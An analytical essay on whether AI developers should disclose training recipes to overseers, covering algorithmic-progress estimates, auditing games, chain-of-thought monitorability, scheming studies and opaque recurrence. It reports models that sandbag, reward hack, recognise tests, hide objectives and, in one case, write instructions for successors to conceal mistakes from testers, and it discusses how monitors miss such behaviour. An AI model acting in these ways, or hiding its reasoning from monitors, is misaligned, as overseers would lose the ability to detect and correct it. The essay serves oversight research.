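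Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that developers needed half as much pretraining compute to match a given score after about 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was wide, running from 4.5 months to 14.3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each capability level, it fitted a trend line to the models that had set a new record for the least compute needed to reach that level. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using the author's own weights was a 60-fold fall.

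The last column below shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall to a tenth at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 28 months |
| Best guess of an Epoch AI researcher | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

The guess of 10 comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author gives an 80% range of 2 to 50. The studies collected there give estimates from 1.1 to 300. These vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers sometimes fit a line to only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar compute budgets and found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale.

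It is also unclear how much of the fall in compute requirements that these studies measure comes from new inventions that could leak. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of it may come from applying a few inventions at a larger scale. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A leaked method whose advantage grows with scale would help a wealthy rival much more than a small group with a few chips.

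The Epoch researcher suspects that better data accounts for much of the rest. If so, data choices are among the most valuable parts of a recipe.

### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of open models catching up quickly began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched several of o1-preview's test scores. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4.3 months. By comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of machine-learning tasks.

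DeepSeek also seems to have used less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 computing operations to train. Its figure for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as high.

Other companies may have been even faster. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports, based on word of mouth, that Anthropic had rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so rivals may have been further behind than the announcement dates indicate.

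Perhaps the most useful thing OpenAI revealed was that the approach worked. Once rivals know that something is possible, they can put their best people on it without worrying that it is a dead end. OpenAI revealed this by launching a product, and no restriction on auditors could have prevented it. DeepSeek then published an account of its own method, so anyone could read about how to train a reasoning model.

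### The routes of spread

Followers can catch up in at least five ways, and only some of them involve learning the leader's recipe.

| Route | What the follower gets | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method, in as much detail as its inventor gives | The inventor's decision to withhold it |
| Staff moves and gossip | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Better pay; waiting periods between jobs |
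| Independent rediscovery | A similar method, after paying for experiments | Lack of compute or skilled researchers |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the capability, without the method | Blocking suspicious accounts; limiting access to the model |
| Theft | Documents, code or the model itself | Security, with few copies and few readers |

Publication helps both leaders and followers, because large companies still read academic papers and can copy whatever open developers release. Staff also move in both directions. OpenAI researchers have gone to the French company Mistral, but early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sought outside investment for the first time partly to keep its researchers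 from leaving for ByteDance and Tencent.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how much outsiders can rediscover. A small academic team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, the team had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold's 90%. The gap suggests that the undisclosed details improved accuracy.

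Training on a rival's outputs, called distillation in the industry, requires even less knowledge of the recipe. A company asks the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could have produced 100 billion tokens of training data. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's ability to smaller models.

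The results are uneven, however. One of those smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 93% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%, but only 49% on a graduate-level science test where R1 scored 72%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than expected from its other scores.

Nobody can say how much theft has shortened the lag, because successful thefts often stay hidden.

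A rival that catches up in four months therefore hasn't necessarily seen the leader's recipe. It may have invented a different method, trained on the leader's outputs, or tuned its model to the benchmarks. There is some evidence that recipes do not spread completely. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they already had the leaders' settings.

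The measured lag also comes from a period when the leading companies kept their recipes secret, so it doesn't show that secrecy is pointless. If those companies had published everything, the lag might have been two months, and followers would have spent less to catch up.

### The cost of a leak at different times

The value of a secret method falls as rivals approach the point at which they would have had it anyway. Suppose a developer first uses a method internally at month 0 and releases a model built with it after H months. Rivals work out the method L months after the release. If someone discloses the method at month t, the developer loses this much of its lead:

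months lost = H + L − t, or zero if the result is negative

The formula assumes that rivals learn nothing before the release and can use a disclosed method immediately. The table sets L at four months and compares a release at month 0 with one after eight months of internal use.

| Disclosure | Release at month 0 | Release at month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak at month 1 | 3 of 4 months lost | 11 of 12 months lost |
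| Leak at month 3 | 1 of 4 months lost | 9 of 12 months lost |
| Report published at month 6 | Nothing lost | 6 of 12 months lost |

The sceptic is largely right if the release is immediate. Even three months may be too high an estimate for the early leak, because a rival also needs time to train a model. If training takes three months, a rival that catches up at month 4 must have started at month 1, so it already had the method when the leak occurred.

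If internal use lasts eight months, the report at month 6 comes out before the product, when rivals may not know the method exists. A publication rule that was harmless in the first case would give away half the developer's lead here.

A lab can realistically use a training method internally for a long time before releasing a model built with it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025, and its researchers must have been using the underlying methods before the announcement.

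The table shows the damage if a recipe leaks, but an auditor under a confidentiality agreement will probably never leak it. Suppose the chance of a leak at month 1 is 2%. The expected loss is about two days of lead with an immediate release (0.02 × 3 months) and about a week with a delayed release (0.02 × 11 months). Publication makes disclosure certain, so the whole loss in the table applies. The sceptic's argument therefore supports showing recipes to overseers much more strongly than it supports publishing them.

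### Arguments for keeping methods secret

Defenders of secrecy can reply that the most valuable methods are the ones that have not yet spread. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures may understate the true gap because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use, and they may not know which results to try to reproduce. Methods can still spread through staff moves and theft, but an auditor inside the company could be one of very few outsiders who know them. The claim that auditors add little to the spread of methods is weakest here, because these methods have few other ways to spread.

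A short lead may also be worth more than it used to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the possibility that AI systems that can do AI research would improve their successors' software, and that those successors would then improve it faster still. Progress would speed up if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubled the software's efficiency, and fizzle out if efficiency less than doubled. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

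Even a modest acceleration makes a secret more valuable. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did a year earlier. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap even if rivals' computing power keeps pace.

This is a serious argument for limiting leaks, but it doesn't clearly favour keeping overseers out. If a company can make eight months of progress in four, a regulator relying on old information is also further behind. Stricter controls on auditors' staff would address leaks without putting regulators even further behind. Lack of compute may also limit the acceleration, particularly if the most important methods work well only at large scale.

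Criminals and terrorists are a separate problem because, unlike rival companies, they lack the researchers to rediscover a method and the chips to use it. A four-month lag between companies therefore doesn't mean that terrorists will be able to train a frontier model four months after OpenAI does.

Such people are more likely to wait for someone else to release a capable open model. They then need no recipe and can remove the safeguards. AISI estimates that one attempt at its long network attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5, which got further. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later open model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

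AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. If a leaked recipe helps an open-weight developer release its next model two months sooner, defenders lose two months. That loss could matter a great deal to hospitals or power companies, regardless of what the leak costs the closed model's developer in sales.

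Each published method that saves compute carries a further risk, because it brings the training of dangerous models closer to the reach of people whom nobody is monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments could limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters, but only while training a dangerous model requires one.

### What delayed publication can solve

A developer could publish its methods once rivals have had time to catch up. Academics could then check old safety claims and learn how training affects a model's behaviour, and the developer would lose little. This seems a sensible compromise for an ordinary commercial secret.

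It would be better to start the delay at release than when the developer first uses the method, because a six-month delay from first use would expose a method that the developer had kept internal for eight months. The right delay would still vary by method, and a better trigger might be the appearance of a comparable method elsewhere. After DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, for example, OpenAI had much less reason to hide the basic technique behind o1, though it could still have had good reasons to withhold its environments and data.

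Delayed publication doesn't help an overseer who has to act before the report comes out. A regulator deciding at month 8 whether a company has adequate safeguards cannot wait for a report due at month 12. An auditor investigating possible sabotage by an internal model may need the training records before any release. Regulators and auditors need confidential access from the start, even if the public has to wait.

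A delay also does not make every method safe to publish. Competitors may lose interest in a recipe after a year, but it could still help a small group that has just acquired enough chips to use it. If the main danger is that many more people could build a harmful model, no fixed delay is obviously long enough, and the developer may be right never to publish the method.

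## Whether safeguards can be judged without knowing how a model was trained

Showing training records to overseers is worth the effort and the risk of a leak only if the records would change their judgement. People who favour reporting only results doubt that the records would often do so. Researchers have partly tested this by hiding faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

### Auditing games

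In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret fault, and another group tries to identify it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the developer wanted, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

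This is the game that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which the losing team could only query the model. The loss is understandable. If a model has learned to hide its objective, an auditor who can only ask questions has to guess what to ask about, while one with the training data can search it for the material that produced the objective. Still, one loss among four teams is weak evidence, since that team may just have been less skilled or less lucky. A second game, from 2025, provides similar evidence. Some models in it were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

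Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each version its behaviour with either sample conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, then trained it not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

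| Tools available to the auditor | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

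A second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the last three tools. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The three best tools in this experiment did not use the model's internals, which seems to weaken the case for deep access. Tools that did use them raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. The auditor never had the training data, so the experiment can't show how much that data would have helped.

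The best tools worked partly by making the model reproduce its training data. One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When the auditor made it write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to investigate. The auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor with access to the training data could have found the same clue by reading it.

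The developer's training method also affected how strongly an unsuccessful search suggested that a model had no fault. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor would therefore miss an existing fault about half the time in the first case and nearly four times in five in the second. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because brief, narrow training leaves clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually.

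*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers planted biases in a set of clinical models. An AI auditor with black-box tools did better the more openly a model used the bias in its chain of thought, with a correlation of 0.79. The later experiments therefore suggest that an outside audit works much better on some kinds of training than on others, and that it often relies on the model's reasoning being candid. They don't confirm that an auditor always needs the weights and the data.

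### The same score under different training

A good result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have done worse. In terms of odds:

odds of safety after the test = odds before × P(good result if safe) ÷ P(good result if unsafe)

Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe. If a safe model would pass a test 98% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, a pass raises the overseer's confidence to about 97%. But if the developer's training would have taught even an unsafe model to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 91%. The overseer can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

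### Clean reasoning

If a developer's graders look only at outcomes, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their graders often wrote phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

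If training also penalises bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and others, warn that grading the reasoning could make it a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions. A chain of thought that shows no bad intentions would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that such grading might teach models to reason more safely.

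Training can put pressure on the reasoning even if no grader reads it:

- The same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give pleasant answers may change its reasoning too.
- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and be influenced by it, and the developer may then train a grader on their ratings.
- A developer that reads the reasoning to find and repair flawed tasks may, over many training runs, end up favouring models that cheat without mentioning it.

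Developers can also grade the reasoning by mistake. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that this had happened in some training runs for models it had released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It said it still aimed to avoid grading chains of thought and was improving its internal processes to prevent further accidents.

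*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If an overseer had asked either company earlier whether its graders read the chain of thought, the company might have answered "no" honestly but incorrectly.

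One could reply that an overseer doesn't need to know about the graders if it can measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI now publishes monitorability results in its system cards and has added them to the cards of models going back to o3. It has also released test data and code so that other companies can report comparable figures. Monitorability results reveal very little about the training recipe.

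OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own reasoning when told to, for example by asking it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

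OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in later tests, GPT-6 Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Astra could sandbag without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

An overseer could act on these findings without knowing the training recipe, for instance by requiring safeguards that don't rely on the chain of thought. But the tests mainly show what Astra can do when instructed. To judge whether it might hide its reasoning without being told to, an overseer would want to know whether training ever rewarded it for doing so.

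### Good scores on alignment tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They taught the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then ran 26 tests, most of them unlike the training.

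| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions a possible test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The training seems to have been very effective, but the second row makes this less certain. Apollo Research thinks part of the improvement probably came from the models becoming more aware of their situation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models believing they were being tested.

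An overseer could ask the developer whether it had trained the model on similar tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports his view that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained the model to do well on that test.

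But a "no" wouldn't settle the matter, because models can learn to recognise tests without practising on them. Apollo Research saw much higher rates of test awareness in an experimental OpenAI model that had capability training but no safety training. By the end of such training, OpenAI sometimes found it difficult to tell from the model's reasoning whether it thought it was in an alignment test. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* also lists a July 2026 study which found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards.

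Access to the model's internals may be more useful here than access to its training recipe. When Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview, it found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. The model mentioned a test in only 0.8% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed such awareness inside its models, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to run the same experiments, which they could do without seeing any training data.

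### Ignorance of dangerous subjects

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous biology for at least three reasons. The developer may have removed the subject from the training data, so the model never learned it. The model may know the subject but refuse to help. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

These differences matter most if an attacker could obtain the weights. Casper and colleagues cite experiments showing that fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples can undo refusal training. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which is presumably slower and requires more expertise. An overseer might therefore accept weaker protection for the weights of a model that lacks the knowledge than for one that has it but refuses to share it.

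Safety training may leave a model's hidden goals in place, as well as its hidden knowledge. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, researchers gave a model the secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then gave it alignment training. The model stopped showing the goal, but certain prompts brought it back, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. In another experiment, further training for performance alone weakened the effects of a model's safety training. Knowing the order of the training stages could therefore help an overseer, even if the developer gives no details of any stage.

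An auditor who hasn't seen the training recipe can still partly test whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. If a version without refusal training answers questions on the subject, the model clearly has the knowledge. If that version can't answer them, the auditor can fine-tune it to see whether the ability appears. But a week of unsuccessful fine-tuning doesn't prove that a determined attacker would fail after three months. A statement that the developer filtered the subject out of the training data would make the result more convincing and would reveal hardly anything about the rest of the data.

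The overseer would still have to know how well the filter worked, since it may have missed documents or removed only the most obvious ones. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model with a search tool from finding the removed material online, so the developer would need other safeguards for that.

### A monitor's record

The number of problems a monitor finds depends on where the developer uses it. Suppose a monitor watches 90% of a company's AI agents and catches 95% of their misbehaviour. If misbehaviour is equally common among all agents, the monitor catches about 86% of the total. If half of it occurs among the unwatched 10%, the monitor catches only about 48%. An overseer who knows only the 95% figure can't tell which case applies.

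A monitor might not cover training. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. A company that monitored only its customers' use of the finished model would have missed this.

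OpenAI reports that it monitors all of Astra's activity during internal development and use, including the chain of thought, and all external use in which the model works with tools. This disclosure is useful to an overseer and reveals almost nothing about how to build the model, but someone still has to check it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw.

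How a developer uses the monitor's findings also matters. OpenAI writes that monitoring shows it where it can improve alignment, which is a sensible use. But if the company trains its next model on cases the monitor caught, a later drop in flags may partly mean that the model has learned what the monitor detects. The developer could keep a second monitor out of training and report its results separately. An overseer would then need to know only that the second monitor had played no part in training.

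### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine both training and results. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the four topics Apollo will study.

| What Apollo will examine | Is it a claim about training? |
|---|---|
| Whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control | Yes |
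| Whether tests can bring out subversive behaviour | Partly: the model may have practised on similar tests or learned to recognise them |
| Whether subversion occurs when OpenAI uses models internally | No, although some internal use takes place during training |
| Whether monitors can detect reasoning about subversion | Partly: graders and architecture can both make reasoning harder to read |

Only the first question is directly about training, but an evaluator would need some training information to interpret the answers to at least two of the others. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records that include the available reasoning and rewards, and query access to intermediate checkpoints.

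Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) bases its case for studying the training run on the risk that final tests could miss a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that this could happen if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. Testers might detect the scheming in an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model learned to hide it.

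Apollo, which hopes to carry out these assessments, says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen a real case from start to finish. The proposal doesn't require evaluators to see the whole training recipe. They could first test several checkpoints, then ask for training data only from the period when a worrying change appeared.

### An architecture that makes reasoning harder to read

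Architecture is the hardest case because a design choice can give a developer a commercial advantage and also weaken a safeguard. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers to produce each token. An ordinary transformer can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by outputting it as a token. Korbak and colleagues argue that sufficiently long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, where people can usually understand them.

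A developer can weaken this constraint by sending information through some of the layers several times before the model writes anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. The total depth is:

depth = layers used once + (layers in the loop × number of passes) = 2 + (2 × 3) = 8

The model can then do eight layers of processing between tokens instead of four. More depth can improve its answers, but it also lets the model do more reasoning without writing anything a monitor could read.

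Around the time of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses a method of this kind, called "opaque recurrence". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* relays the report and OpenAI's reply that its use in Astra is limited, which suggests that Astra uses the method to some extent. The public evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

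| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitors can detect less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI confirmed it and called the decrease "substantial" |
| Astra runs some layers repeatedly | The Information reported it; OpenAI described the use as limited |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki said so |
| The repeated layers caused the fall in monitorability | Unconfirmed |

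Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher cited by Sify, warned against assuming the last point and considers the connection much weaker than some headlines suggested. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI later studied its models from GPT-5 to Astra and linked the general decline in readable reasoning to architecture, training methods, greater capability and efforts to save computing power. That makes a role for architecture more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from repeated layers.

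If the only decision is whether to allow the release of Astra, there is a good argument that results are enough. OpenAI disclosed the decline without describing the architecture, so an overseer already knows to rely less on the chain of thought and could require other safeguards.

But an overseer also needs to know whether the problem can be fixed. If graders caused the decline, OpenAI might reverse it by changing the training or returning to an earlier checkpoint. If the architecture caused it, better training might not be enough, and a successor with more repeated layers could be even harder to monitor. The overseer would need to respond differently in the two cases, even if the monitorability score were the same.

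Commercial pressure makes this more urgent. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. *Caution*, an opinion piece in Mint, argues that OpenAI has started a dangerous race by pursuing the cheaper, less readable approach. Rivals may well follow if it saves them money, whatever they think of the effect on safety.

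Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, suggested in 2025 that developers who choose a less monitorable architecture should document that decision in the system card. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports the fall in monitorability but doesn't mention the architecture. Korbak and Balesni, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, have since urged the company to preserve monitorability, as thezvi reports.

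OpenAI could disclose a limit on depth without revealing the design. For example, a model with a depth of 240 could have 240 ordinary layers, 40 ordinary layers and 100 that each run twice, or 60 ordinary layers and 60 that each run three times. A rival that knew only the total would still have to discover which design worked best. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a disclosure of this kind, although GPT-4's depth is not public. An overseer would need to be told that figure in confidence to interpret the limit.

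The overseer would also need to know that the model has no other way to carry unwritten reasoning forward. If the model could pass internal results directly from the end of one step to the start of the next, it could reason across many tokens without writing the important parts down, and a limit on the depth of each step would provide little protection. A developer could state that no such path exists and let an evaluator check the code that runs the model.

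A depth limit doesn't show how much a model can work out within it, because a later model might reason better with the same number of layers. Korbak and colleagues recommend testing how well models solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. An overseer would learn most of what it needs to know from the depth limit and the test results, and the rest of the architecture could usually stay secret. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, but they could ask for the depth limit and the test results.

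### Facts about what training did not do

Several of these disclosures form a useful middle category, in that they concern training but describe something the developer avoided or a limit it observed. A rival gains little from them because they rule out only a few methods and don't reveal how the developer obtained its results.

| The developer's statement | What an overseer learns | How it could mislead |
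|---|---|---|
| No grader read the chain of thought | Clean reasoning is stronger evidence of good behaviour | Other parts of training may have put pressure on the reasoning |
| We did not train on these tests or close copies of them | A good score is more likely to carry over to new situations | The model may still recognise a test |
| We removed documents on certain dangerous subjects | A low score is more likely to mean real ignorance | The filter may have missed some, or the model may find them online |
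| We never used this monitor's findings in training | The model has had less chance to learn what the monitor misses | The company may have trained on findings from a very similar monitor |
| The model cannot exceed a stated depth between tokens | There is a limit on unwritten reasoning at each step | A better model may do more within the same limit |

An overseer can often check such a statement by looking for a single counterexample in the records, which suits the verified queries described earlier. OpenAI made such a statement when it clarified which of Astra's alignment tests it had built only after training. The accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic shows why someone should check the records even when the developer is honest.

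A list of things the developer didn't do could be accurate and still miss an effect that comes from many decisions together. Apollo describes a developer that notices bad reasoning, trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. No grader ever reads the chain of thought, but after enough rounds the effect may be much the same as if one had.

Apollo proposes detecting it through process reviews, in which a developer records what went wrong during training and how it responded. Apollo thinks these reviews would be much easier to arrange than an inspection of the training data, because the developer could redact technical details. But researchers don't yet know how much of this correction is acceptable. An overseer might learn that a company had intervened 40 times and have no standard for judging whether that was too many.

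Some questions also can't be usefully answered with a "no". To find out whether training encouraged subversion, an evaluator has to know what the graders rewarded and what the model did to earn those rewards. The cause might be one faulty task, which would be fairly easy to repair, or a weak incentive spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo also wants evaluators to know details such as how the developer filters out bad attempts, because these details affect what the model learns.

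Some details of how a model was trained are hard to protect once an evaluator has seen them. Apollo points out that training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. But a person can remember an important algorithm or a source of training tasks and describe it in a few sentences. When a question about safeguards depends on such details, the developer has to trust the evaluator with them or leave the overseer without a reliable answer.

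## Whether alignment methods can be disclosed without advancing capability

A developer can easily publish its alignment research while keeping its capability research secret when the two are separate. For example, filtering documents about nerve agents out of the training data makes a model safer without making it a better programmer. But much alignment work is harder to separate because it consists of getting a model to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for.

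### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it often ignored its users' instructions. OpenAI improved it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices between answers determine the reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps that produced the new model, InstructGPT:

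1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the first model towards whatever scored well.

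The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version of the method, training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula predicts that contractors will prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. Nothing in the formula concerns safety. The model becomes more honest if the contractors prefer honest answers, and better at programming if they prefer working code.

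The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased on two standard tests.

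The small model did not contain more knowledge than the large one. RLHF even lowered scores on some public tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and largely removed by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third step. But the cost of running a model rises roughly with its number of parameters, so a rival who read the paper learned how to please customers with a model that cost perhaps a hundredth as much to run. OpenAI could not have published only the safety part of the method, because the same rewards made the model both safer and more useful.

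### The dispute over RLHF's net effect

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a blog post from early 2023. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that keeping models unhelpful would only delay progress, because people would underestimate them for longer and then advance more abruptly. In his view, RLHF helped safety by letting researchers move on to harder problems, such as models that mislead the people rating them. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

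Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that he thought RLHF had done much more to speed up AI. He saw it as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. He also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF, since the only other capabilities lab with its own system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product that anyone could easily try. He later estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

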